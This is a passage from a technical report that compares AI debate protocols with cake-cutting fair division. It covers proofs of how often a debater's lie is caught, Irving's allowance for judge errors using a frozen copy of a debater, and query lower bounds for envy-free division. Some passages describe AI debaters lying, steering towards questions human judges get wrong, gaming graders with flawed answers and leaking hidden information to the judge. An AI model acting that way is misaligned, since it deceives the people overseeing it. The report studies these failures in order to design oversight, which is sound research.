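**Claim.** If Alice's answer to the question is false and Bob uses the weights from the dual, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does.

**Proof.** Suppose the answer Alice defends at some level is false. If her answers don't fit the agreed rule, or her split is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise, let F be the set of sub-claims she has answered falsely. Correcting every answer in F would make the rule give the true answer, which is the opposite of hers, so F is a sensitive block.

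By the dual's constraint, the weights t(i) in F add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because the split passed the fragility check. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in F with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer one level down. The same argument applies at each of the d levels, so with probability at least 1/ρ^d she either loses on the way or is still defending a false answer at the end, where the judge contradicts her. ∎

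The proof follows Li and colleagues. It assumes that the rule gives the true answer when all the sub-claims have true answers. Alice must therefore also lose if she proposes a split for which this isn't clearly true, and the judge must be able to check whether it is.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64 in each run. The debaters can repeat the debate to raise this chance. After 300 runs, the probability that Bob has never caught Alice is at most (63/64)^300, or 0.9%. The judge answers one question per run, so 300 in total, while the whole argument has 970,299 end points if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of the three levels.

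An honest Alice never loses a run if she can find a suitable argument and answer every sub-claim in it correctly, so one loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. The designer shouldn't decide by the majority of runs, because a dishonest Alice could win 63 out of 64.

Exaggerating a true conclusion doesn't help either. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so Alice's conclusion is right, but the limit on fragility is 4. She has to say yes to at least 66 papers to get under the limit, and 16 of those answers are false. In a debate with one level, Bob picks a false one 24% of the time. After 17 runs he has caught her with a probability of about 99%, and she loses if she is caught.

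The rule that one loss decides the outcome also requires a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge answers 1% of final questions wrongly at random, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 runs. The designer would then have to compare loss rates, which are 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a liar. A rough calculation suggests that telling the two rates apart with 99% confidence takes about 1,500 runs.

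### How few questions could be enough

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole argument tree, can talk to Alice freely and may ask m questions. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and the end points are all different questions. Then, for any checker, changing some of the answers at the end points can reverse the truth of the original claim while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

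To be right 99% of the time in both situations, a checker therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 63 questions, compared with about 300 in the protocol. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d, so better rules could reduce the number of questions by only a constant factor.

The argument is easiest to see when the proof being checked has ten steps. If a checker asks five questions, they must ask about some step at most half the time. If only that step is false, then at least half the time the checker sees exactly what they would have seen if the whole proof were true. For other rules, the argument uses the weights on blocks. A block drawn in proportion to those weights contains any given sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ, so on average it receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's questions. At least one block must therefore receive no more than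 that fraction.

With several levels, errors can be nested inside other errors. Some block of top-level sub-claims attracts at most 1/ρ of the questions. Within each of those sub-claims, some smaller block attracts at most 1/ρ of the questions asked there, and so on down to the end points. False answers placed at the end points reached this way attract at most 1/ρ^d of all the questions after d levels. Gilmer and colleagues had already studied how fractional block sensitivity behaves when one function is nested inside another, and Li and colleagues note that this earlier work gives a bound of the same size.

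The bound applies to each tree separately. Alice might still find a less fragile argument for the same conclusion, in which case the judge would need fewer questions.

Li and colleagues' bound also depends on Bob not knowing where the flaw is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge has to read only Bob's pointer and check that step, which takes about 23 bits of reading for a computation with a million steps. Li and colleagues' bound is much higher because it also counts the questions Bob would have to ask to find the flaw.

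Another way to avoid the bound is to know something about how the answers are produced. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a checker needs just one question if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a function whose values at some points constrain its values at others. Nobody has such a formula for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it, though they hope some weaker assumption about its structure might help.

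### A safe strategy in a debate

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice when she has a suitable argument, because telling the truth wins every run. Bob's random pick is safe in a single run, but it is not dominant. If he knew that Alice always put her false answers in papers by one author, he would do better to pick those.

Dora's safe cut had the same limitation, since she could have done better if she had known Felix's tastes. Bob's weights guarantee him a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer at each split, even in the worst case the limit allows. No other way of picking could guarantee more if Alice can hide her errors wherever she likes. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* uses the minimax theorem to solve a contest of this kind, in which one player chooses which entry of a list to check and the other chooses where the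 list is wrong.

Repetition closes most of the gap between a safe strategy and a dominant one. After 300 runs with ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob has at least a 99.1% chance of having caught a false answer, so even perfect information about Alice's habits could raise that chance by at most 0.9 percentage points.

This is the closest known counterpart in debate to a safe strategy in cake cutting. Bob only has to understand how Alice's answers support her conclusion. He doesn't need to predict her, match her ability or know whether any of her answers is true. Knowing where the flaw is gives Alice no advantage here beyond what the proof already allows for, whereas in prover–estimator debate she can use that knowledge against a Bob who lacks it.

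Alice has a narrower guarantee than a player in a cake-cutting protocol, because she can secure a win only if the truth has a sturdy argument that she can find. If the only argument for the truth is fragile, she loses by presenting it. In a single run with ρ = 4 and d = 3, she might instead win up to 98.4% of the time by defending the false answer. In such cases, honesty has no advantage over lying until the debaters repeat the debate often enough, and even then the best she can do is decline to answer.

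Since Bob's safe strategy requires no knowledge of the subject, an ordinary program could play his part. Chen and colleagues go further and remove the second debater. They point out that debate depends on two equally able AI systems, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their protocol, one system proves its result to a checker, who tests a sample of the human judgements the result relies on. If the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of all those judgements are wrong, the number of questions the checker needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. They suggest making results robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

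Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. In the example with the instrument and three trials, equal weights guarantee only a 25% chance of finding an error, while Bob's unequal weights guarantee 40%. Chen and colleagues' protocol requires a full description of the computation at the start, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can split each claim as she comes to it.

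None of these guarantees covers everything Alice might do with a true answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which a debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. They found that a debater can alter each report by too little for the opponent to dispute, and so give the judge information about a matter outside the debate. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If Alice can answer only yes or no, she has no probabilities to alter, but she still chooses which of many sturdy arguments the judge will see.

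### Objecting and trimming

Bob's right to object to a fragile split resembles the right to trim in the last diminisher protocol, where any player who thinks a piece is too large may cut it down. The comparison is this report's own. In both cases, one player makes a proposal, another can object to its size, and nobody has to rule on private information to settle the matter.

Last diminisher discourages false objections by making the last trimmer take the piece. The debate needs no such penalty for Bob, because fragility depends only on the agreed rule and Alice's answers, which are public. Bob can prove his objection by listing sensitive blocks with their weights, which anyone can check, so a false objection fails. If Alice says yes to 50 of 99 papers, he lists the 50 papers as separate blocks and gives each a weight of 1. Anyone can see that reversing any one of those answers reverses the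 majority, that no paper's weight exceeds its limit of 1, and that the total is 50.

Trimming corrects the proposed piece and lets the game continue, whereas Bob's objection ends the debate and Alice loses. A designer could instead let Alice withdraw a fragile split and offer another. As long as she does so before Bob picks a sub-claim, his chance of catching a lie stays the same, and an honest Alice doesn't lose just because her first split was fragile.

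### Who should set the limit

Li and colleagues have the protocol's designer fix ρ in advance, and they describe the choice as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them. The rest of this analysis is original to this report.

A designer who doesn't know the subject can easily set the limit, ρ, too low or too high. If ρ is 4, Alice needs the support of 66 of the 99 papers. With 65, her argument's fragility is 4.06, and she loses even though she is right by a wide margin. If ρ is 50, she can defend a majority of just 50 papers, but a debate with three levels then needs about 576,000 runs to catch a liar 99% of the time. Alice knows how sturdy her argument is, so the designer might let her set the limit herself.

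Suppose Alice can name any ρ, and the number of runs stays at 300. A lying Alice will name a large number because it lets her use more fragile splits. If she names 50 and finds splits that fragile at all three levels, Bob may have only a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching her in each run, and she survives all 300 runs 99.8% of the time. An honest Alice wins at any limit her argument satisfies, so she has no reason to name a small number, and the judge can't tell from the number whether Alice is lying.

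Bob can't set the limit either. If he is defending the wrong side, he will name 1, and nearly every honest argument will fail.

One remedy is to make the number of runs rise with ρ. If the debaters play 4.61N runs, where N = ρ^d, a liar's chance of escaping is at most 1% whatever ρ she names, because (1 − 1/N)^(4.61N) is always below 0.01. She therefore no longer gains from a large ρ. But an honest Alice still doesn't care how large ρ is, and a careless choice could leave the judge with hundreds of thousands of questions.

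The designer can solve that problem by deducting points from Alice for each run. For example, she could gain 1 point if the judge accepts her answer, lose 1 if the judge doesn't, lose 0.0001 points per run either way, and score zero if she declines to answer. With three levels, she would lose about 0.03 points for runs at a limit of 4 and about 58 at a limit of 50. An honest Alice will name the smallest limit that her argument satisfies, or decline to answer if that limit is above roughly 13. A liar can expect to lose at least 0.98 points, plus the deduction for runs.

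A charge against Alice's score can also replace the extra runs as an incentive for honesty, but it doesn't give the judge the evidence those runs would provide. With a single run, a liar's average score before any charge is at most 1 − 2/ρ^d, so a charge of that size leaves her with nothing to gain. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the charge is 0.969, and an honest Alice keeps 0.031. That small difference could reward honesty over a long period of training, but a judge who saw only one run might still accept a liar's answer 98% of the time.

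It matters that Alice pays for the runs and not Bob. Suppose Bob paid 0.001 points per run and won 1 point for catching a lie. At a limit of 4, the runs would be worth paying for if he thought there was more than a 6.4% chance that Alice was lying. At a limit of 50, he would pay 125 points on average to win 1, even if he were sure she was lying, so he would never check. A lying Alice would therefore name 50 to stop him from checking.

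Alice could also commit to a limit on the whole argument instead of one for each level. The proof divides Bob's chance of success by the fragility of each split in turn, so only the product of the fragilities along each path matters. Limiting the product to 64 gives him the same one chance in 64 as a limit of 4 at each of three levels, but it lets Alice exceed 4 at one level if the others are less fragile. For example, she could defend a ten-step argument if each step rested on three successful trials, of which two were enough, and each trial rested on three checks, of which two were enough. The product is 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5, which is below 64. With a limit of 4 per level, she would lose at the first split, which has a fragility of 10.

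## Commitments about where the human judge may be wrong

The debate protocols described so far treat the human judge's answers as correct, apart from occasional random slips. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a protocol for judges who make systematic mistakes. Bob commits in advance to a limited set of questions on which nobody should trust the judge, and he may replace the judge's answers to them. Alice can win only if her argument would still hold with errors in any set of answers that small.

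### Errors that repetition cannot remove

A designer can deal with random mistakes by asking several judges. If each of nine judges has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if a question is so misleading that each judge has an 80% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, says that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, so adding judges may only make a wrong answer look more certain.

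Training can make the problem worse by rewarding AI systems that find these mistakes. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares such a system to a student whose tests are written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks even when it knows they are flawed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In a debate, Alice could learn to steer towards final questions that people tend to get wrong.

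In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate protocol for judges whose answers vary at random. They left open whether debate could also work with a judge who is wrong on an arbitrary but limited set of questions. Irving's proposal addresses that problem.

### An allowance for errors

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. To make "a fraction of questions" precise, he uses a distribution, μ, which says how likely each question is to come up. The protocol adds three rules to an ordinary debate:

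1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks some of all possible questions as untrustworthy.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate calls for the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

According to the UK AISI post, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. If her claim is false, Bob can mark exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong, because they fit within his allowance, and correct the answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge were never wrong, and Alice loses. If her claim is true, Bob may use his allowance to turn right answers into wrong ones, so she needs an argument that survives whatever he marks.

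Suppose there are only ten possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 0.1, so Bob can mark one question. If Alice's argument rests on a single answer, he marks that question, reverses the answer and wins, even if the judge was right. If her argument rests on a majority of five answers and the judge agrees with her on four, Bob can reverse only one of them, which leaves her with three, still a majority. The table shows what happens when Bob can mark more questions.

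| Alice's argument | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Three of five answers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Four of five answers | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| All five answers | Survives | Survives | Fails |

Protection against false claims requires a large enough ε. Suppose only two of the five answers should be yes, so Alice's claim is false. If the judge wrongly says yes to a third, she seems to have a majority, but Bob marks that question and corrects it. If the judge wrongly says yes to two questions, Bob can correct only one, and Alice wins with a false claim. The judge is then wrong on 20% of questions, which breaks the assumption.

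Alice may also combine weak arguments. Suppose she has two arguments for a true claim, each resting on the answer to a different question. Bob can mark only one of the two questions, so if Alice knows which one he marked, she uses the argument that rests on the other. In effect, Bob divides the questions and Alice chooses from the unmarked ones. If she had to choose her argument first, Bob would mark the question it rests on.

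### Committing to something too large to write down

A classifier has to give a verdict on every possible question. Even if each question were a string of 100 binary digits, a full list would need more than 10³⁰ entries. Bob can't write that list, but he also can't be allowed to decide during the debate. If the debate ends with a single question to the judge and Bob could wait to see it, he would mark only that question, stay within his allowance and win every time.

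Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the designer saves a copy of Bob as he is at that moment.
2. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the other parties ask Cliff. The designer resets him to the saved state after each answer, so that one answer can't influence the next.
3. The designer draws random questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many.
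4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff marks.

Alice and Bob both continue from the state in which the designer froze Cliff, so both know what he will do. The check in step 3 takes little effort because only Cliff has to answer, not a person. If ε is 0.001, a sample of 100,000 questions will contain about 100 marked ones if Cliff uses his full allowance and about 200 if he uses twice as much. A cutoff of 150 marked questions will almost always distinguish these cases.

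However, Cliff must already have a sensible policy for every question that might come up. Irving suggests building the classifier gradually as the debate moves down the tree of sub-claims, but he doesn't know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so Bob can't just divide his allowance among the branches. If Bob's computing power is also limited, he can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he can't mark all the judge's errors if they follow no pattern he can describe. Irving thought something meaningful could still be proved in that case, but he wasn't confident.

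### Where the frozen copy comes from

The idea comes from cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup* (2020) to stop debaters from changing what they had meant. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second group contains only 7. A debater who can wait to see which part the opponent attacks will choose whichever meaning is convenient.

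Cross-examination removes that choice. The honest debater picks an earlier statement and questions a copy of its author, saved when the statement was written. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater can attack whatever that answer makes false. If its answers differ when the question is repeated, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a language model can be cross-examined by questioning the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

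People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for copying. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the relevant round, have the opponent settle on an answer, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could go back repeatedly to avoid finishing.

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. No judge could read such a proof, but cross-examination can hold a debater to all of it because the debater's frozen copy will answer a question about any part. Irving's classifier uses the same method for a different object.

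The 2020 team worried that the game might have no stable outcome, because a debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of the same model, but has to agree with its own frozen copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. Cross-examination also does little about small deviations that all point the same way. To catch these, Holland and colleagues propose checking a debater's reports over a sliding window of rounds.

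### Which questions should count

Bob's allowance is a share of questions, so its meaning depends on which questions the designer counts. Irving describes two candidates for μ, a natural distribution of the questions that people normally receive and the induced distribution of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The designer can always estimate the induced distribution from the debaters' behaviour, but may not know the natural one. Irving warns that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that are rare in ordinary life, so a judge who does well on ordinary questions might still be unreliable in debates.

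The choice of μ affects how many errors Bob can correct. Suppose people are wrong only on trick questions, which make up 2% of natural questions, but debaters have learned to make trick questions half of their final questions. If μ is the natural distribution and ε is 0.02, Bob can mark every trick question and correct every error. If μ is the induced distribution, the same ε lets him mark only one trick question in 25. He would need an ε of 0.5 to mark them all, and few honest arguments could survive an ε that large.

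The natural distribution has the opposite drawback, which Wei Dai illustrated in a comment on the post. He replaced the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops. Suppose Alice claims that a particular program stops but can't prove it herself. The oracle's answers are relevant to her claim for only a tiny fraction of all programs, so if all programs are equally likely under μ, Bob can mark all the relevant ones.

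The same could happen with human judges. Suppose natural questions are spread evenly over 10,000 topics and ε is 0.001. Bob can then mark all the questions on ten topics. If Alice's argument about a drug rests on 99 papers in one field, he can reverse the judge's answer on all 99, even if every one supports her.

Dai asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the question under debate. Irving's reply doesn't address this, but in the frozen-copy protocol Bob does choose it afterward. A designer could instead make Bob commit before he sees the question. In theory, this wouldn't hurt an honest Bob, because the judge's errors are the same whatever the debate is about. A dishonest Bob could no longer aim his marks at Alice's topic, so they would help him only if she happened to be assigned one of the ten topics he had marked. In practice, committing early would make Cliff's job even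 harder, since he couldn't concentrate on relevant questions.

Another remedy is to count only the answers that Alice's argument uses, as Chen and colleagues do in their protocol with a single AI system. If ε is 0.1 and the argument uses 99 papers, Bob can reverse nine answers, too few to overturn a majority of 66. But the designer must then assume that the judge is at least 90% accurate within every argument, including ones Alice has built around the judge's weaknesses. This is a much stronger assumption than 90% accuracy on questions in general.

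### How large the allowance should be

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known true answer to compare with the judge's. Irving suggested two approaches.

One way to estimate how often the judges are wrong is to have some of the questions answered more carefully, for example by a team of experts with more time. If the experts disagree with ordinary judges on 30 of 1,000 questions drawn from μ, the judges' error rate is probably between 2% and 4%, provided the experts are right. But the estimate misses any mistake the experts share with the judges, and it requires the designer to know μ, which Irving says is hard. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes checking human judgement against known answers in fields such as mathematics, but cautions that the results may not generalise to fields without known answers.

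Irving's other approach is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need it for many safety settings that reduce what a system can do. In the ten-question example, if Alice can usually get all five answers for a true claim, the designer would find that she fails at 0.3 and settle on 0.2. That value reflects how sturdy her arguments are and doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. The judge could be wrong on 10% of questions or 30%, and at 30% the protocol would be unsafe.

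A second commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and he pointed out that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction, while other causes produce mostly random ones. Such a theory could let more honest arguments survive the allowance. For example, if a designer knew that judges went wrong mainly on questions that flattered them, Bob could be limited to marking those questions.

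### Could the debaters set the allowance themselves?

A designer might hope to use cut and choose to get a sensible ε from the debaters. The analysis below is original and does not come from Irving or the fair division literature.

Dora cuts her cake near the middle because she may end up with either piece. Bob has no similar reason to choose a moderate ε. Any set of marks allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2, so a larger allowance never hurts him and sometimes wins him the debate. For the same reason, a smaller allowance never hurts Alice. If given the choice, Bob will set ε to 1 and rewrite every answer, while Alice will set it to 0 and leave all the judge's errors uncorrected.

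Bob asks for the same room whether he wants to correct errors or create them, and Alice asks for the same limits on that room whether she wants to prevent false corrections or keep errors that help her. The judge therefore can't tell from either request whether the debater is honest.

Suppose Alice sets ε and Bob then chooses whether to defend or attack the claim. Alice has a reason to look for a value that makes both roles equally attractive, but if she finds one, the judge learns nothing from the verdict, as with the result of a fairly handicapped match. With perfect play, there may be no such value. An argument supported by four of five answers survives at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.2, so one role is always certain to win.

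Deducting points for each question Bob marks can produce a value between the extremes. Suppose Alice's argument rests on a majority of five answers. Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that he needs to reverse one answer to overturn it, a 30% chance that he needs to reverse two and a 20% chance that he needs to reverse three. He gains 1 point if he wins and loses a fixed penalty for each question he marks out of the ten. The table gives his average score, with his best choice at each penalty in bold.

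| Questions marked | ε | Chance of winning | Price 0.1 | Price 0.25 | Price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.25 | **0.1** |
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 100% | **0.7** | 0.25 | −0.2 |

The penalty for a mark determines the allowance, and how often the judge is wrong does not affect the calculation. Bob weighs only that penalty against how fragile Alice's argument is.

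Trading marks between the debaters has the same flaw. Under a buy–sell rule, Alice might price a mark at 0.25 points, and Bob would either pay her that amount and use the mark or receive that amount and go without it. Since the mark raises his chance of winning by 50 percentage points, he comes out 0.25 points ahead either way. The price measures how likely one reversed answer is to decide the debate, which is again a fact about the argument.

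ε reflects the judge's reliability only if Bob's score depends on whether the judge was wrong. The designer could send a random sample of marked questions to an expert panel. Suppose Bob gains 1 point when the panel overrules the judge and loses 3 when it agrees with the judge. If he thinks the judge is wrong with probability q, he expects to gain q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 points from a checked mark. He therefore marks only questions on which he is more than 75% sure the judge is wrong, and the share of μ that he marks becomes the allowance.

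This works only if Bob doesn't care too much about winning the debate. If reversing a sound answer wins him 1 point and the panel checks 5% of marks, a 3-point penalty takes away only 0.15 points on average. The penalty would have to exceed 20 points to deter him, and the reward for a correct mark would have to rise too, or he would mark almost nothing. The designer could avoid the conflict by having a separate model do the marking, with no stake in the debate and points awarded only by the panel. The debaters would then have no influence over ε, and any blind spot the panel shared with the judge would remain unmarked.

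## How many questions the referee must ask

Fair division researchers measure a protocol's complexity by how many cut and evaluate questions the referee asks in the worst case. They have proved that some kinds of fairness require a minimum number of questions, and that no finite number is enough for others. Li and colleagues used the same kind of proof to show that a debate needs on the order of ρ^d questions.

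### Proportional shares

The number of questions in Even–Paz halving grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of players. With 1,024 players, each player makes one mark in each of ten rounds, or 10,240 marks in all. In last diminisher, the number of questions grows in proportion to n², and 1,024 players get more than 500,000 chances to trim.

Edmonds and Pruhs proved in *Cake Cutting Really is Not a Piece of Cake* that any deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) needs at least on the order of n log n questions. Since the pieces don't overlap, at least half the players must get pieces no wider than 2/n of the cake. Each of those pieces must still be worth at least 1/n of the cake's value to its owner, so the referee has to find a thin but valuable piece for each of these players.

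Edmonds and Pruhs built valuations that make thin, rich pieces hard to find. One third of the cake holds half the value, and each of the other two thirds holds a quarter. Each third divides in the same way, for about log n levels. A thin piece is rich only if it lies in the most valuable third at more than about 40% of the levels. The proof uses an adversary who answers for the player and reveals as little as possible. On any path through the levels, each answer reveals at most two of the valuable thirds, so the referee must ask each player on the order of log n questions.

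A referee who can make random choices finds a thin, rich piece much faster. The referee picks at random one of the n successive pieces that a player values at 1/n each, and asks the player to mark it off. That piece has at least a 50% chance of being thin, because at most half of the n pieces can be wider than 2/n. But this relies on exact answers. Edmonds and Pruhs thought it too much to ask an heir to value a collection of items to the penny, and they proved that the n log n bound also holds for random protocols if players cut only approximately. *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* (2026) proves the bound for random protocols with exact answers, provided each player must get a single connected piece.

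These bounds count cuts and evaluations together, so they don't settle how many cuts a protocol needs, as *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (2026) points out. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, reports that Arndt, Moseley, Im and Pruhs have since found a proportional protocol that uses only on the order of n cuts, though it needs on the order of n² evaluations. A debate designer has similar reasons to count the judge's time separately from the debaters', because a human judge's time is much scarcer.

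### The falling price of envy-freeness

Procaccia proved in *Thou Shalt Covet Thy Neighbor's Cake* (2009) that an envy-free division among n players takes at least on the order of n² questions. At the time, nobody knew a protocol with a fixed limit on the number of questions for more than three players. Gasarch recalls that in 1990 he and two others in the field believed no such protocol existed, and that the other two tried to prove it. Aziz and Mackenzie found one in 2016, but its limit is a tower of six n's, in which each n is the exponent of the one below.

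The table shows how far the limit has fallen since then. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Date | Limit on the number of questions | With ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tower of six n's | Far too large to write out |
| 2023 | About n^(8n²) | About 10^800 |
| September 2026 | 2^n times a power of n | 1,024 times a power of 10 |
| October 2026 | About n^30, on average | About 10^30 |
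| November 2026 | n^6 log n | About 3.3 million |
| December 2026 | n³ | 1,000 |

Sokolov found the 2023 limit by modifying the Aziz–Mackenzie protocol, and *Cutting Down the Tower* lowered it to a single exponential. The October result, Mackenzie and Suzuki's *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026), uses random choices.

Aziz got the November limit by building on the advantage that Gita had over the holder of the trimmed piece in Selfridge–Conway. One player dominates another if she wouldn't envy him even if he got all the remaining cake. Each round of repairs in Aziz's protocol adds at least one pair in which one player dominates another, and there are fewer than n² such pairs, so the number of rounds is limited. Within a round, the slow step used to be finding which player should hold which trimmed piece. Aziz considers every possible matching at once and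 uses the players' answers to rule out at least half of those left each time. Ten players and ten pieces have about 3.6 million matchings, so about 22 halvings are enough.

*Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) shows that the best deterministic protocols need on the order of n³ questions. The protocol has to compare every player's view of every share, which makes n² comparisons, and it settles each one permanently with an average of order n questions. A matching proof shows that no deterministic protocol can improve on the n³ order, even if all the players value the cake almost evenly. The AI model GPT-6.2 Astra produced most of the text, and the eleven human contributors include Aziz, Mackenzie and Procaccia.

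The tower therefore reflected what researchers knew in 2016 rather than how hard the problem was. A better protocol can reduce an upper bound, but a proved lower bound holds unless the assumptions change. The enormous bounds on the size of Bob's strategy in prover–estimator debate are upper bounds and may fall in the same way, while ρ^d is a lower bound.

### Two valuations with the same answers

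Procaccia's proof shows most clearly how an adversary argument works. The adversary gives answers that are consistent with each other and completes each player's valuation only after the referee has handed out the cake.

**Claim.** If n is a multiple of four, a deterministic protocol that always produces an envy-free division must sometimes ask at least n²/8 questions.

**Proof.** The adversary answers as if every player valued the cake evenly, so that an interval of width 0.3 is worth 0.3. Each question and its answer add at most two new points to what the referee knows about a player. After t questions to Dora, these points divide the cake into at most 2t + 1 intervals. The referee knows what each interval is worth to her but not how that value is spread within it.

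When the referee hands out the cake, at least half the players each get a total width of at most 2/n, because otherwise the widths would add up to more than 1. Suppose Dora is one of these players and has answered fewer than n/4 questions. She then has fewer than n/2 intervals, so at least one is wider than 2/n and is worth more than 2/n to her. That interval is wider than her whole piece, so part of it belongs to someone else, say Felix.

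Two valuations fit everything Dora has said:

- She values the cake evenly.
- All the value of the wide interval lies in Felix's part of it. Wherever Dora's piece covers only part of some other interval, that interval's value lies outside her piece.

Under the uneven valuation, Dora's piece is worth no more than the intervals it contains completely, which is at most 2/n. Felix's is worth more than 2/n to her, so she envies him. The referee can't rule this out without asking her at least n/4 questions. The same is true of at least n/2 players, which makes n²/8 questions. ∎

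With 16 players, the referee must ask eight of them at least four questions each, or at least 32 in all. Suppose the referee asks Dora only three, which divide the cake into sevenths, and then gives every player a sixteenth. If Dora values the cake evenly, she won't envy anyone. But Felix's sixteenth might lie between 2/7 and 3/7 and contain everything she values in that interval. His piece would then be worth about 0.143 to her, while her own might be worth nothing.

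Randomized protocols that are allowed to fail sometimes are still subject to the bound. In *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) start with n players who each value every part of the cake equally. They then pick one player at random and move a little of that player's value onto a narrow spot from a stretch around it that is slightly wider than 1/n. To notice the change, the referee must ask that player about a point in that stretch, and each question has at most about a 2/n² chance of doing so. For 16 players, a protocol that always succeeds needs at least 120 questions on average, and one that succeeds half the time needs at least 56.

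### When no number of questions is enough

The Selfridge–Conway protocol gives three players an envy-free division, but each may get several separate pieces. An envy-free division that gives each player one connected piece always exists, but *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* (Stromquist, 2008) proves that no finite protocol can always find one for three or more players, even with no fixed limit on the number of steps.

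Suppose that two cuts, at points x and y, give pieces with these values:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **Felix** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Gita** | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With cuts at x and y, Dora can take the left piece, Felix the middle and Gita the right, and nobody is envious. If the cuts move further apart, Dora and Felix both insist on the middle piece, and if the cuts move closer together, nobody will accept it. Stromquist keeps the players' valuations close to even, so moving both cuts in the same direction also leaves someone envious. The referee therefore has to find x and y exactly.

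The adversary prevents this by changing the valuations slightly whenever a player is about to mark x or y. All earlier answers remain true, but the correct cuts move. Stromquist compares the referee to someone trying to guess an arbitrary real number who learns only whether each guess is too high or too low.

Exact equality has the same problem even with only two players. A division is equitable if everyone values their own piece equally. In the first chocolate and vanilla example, a cut at 5/11 gives Dora the left-hand piece and Felix the right-hand one, each worth 8/11 to its owner. Mathematicians already knew that such divisions into connected pieces always exist, with everyone getting at least 1/n, but *On the computability of equitable divisions* (2012) proved that no finite algorithm finds them.

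For two players, a short argument shows why. At any point on the cake, add Dora's and Felix's values for everything to its left. A cut is equitable only where this sum is exactly 1. Such a point exists because the sum rises from 0 at the left end to 2 at the right end. But each time the referee learns about a new point between one where the sum is too low and one where it is too high, the adversary can choose answers that make the sum at the new point slightly more or less than 1.

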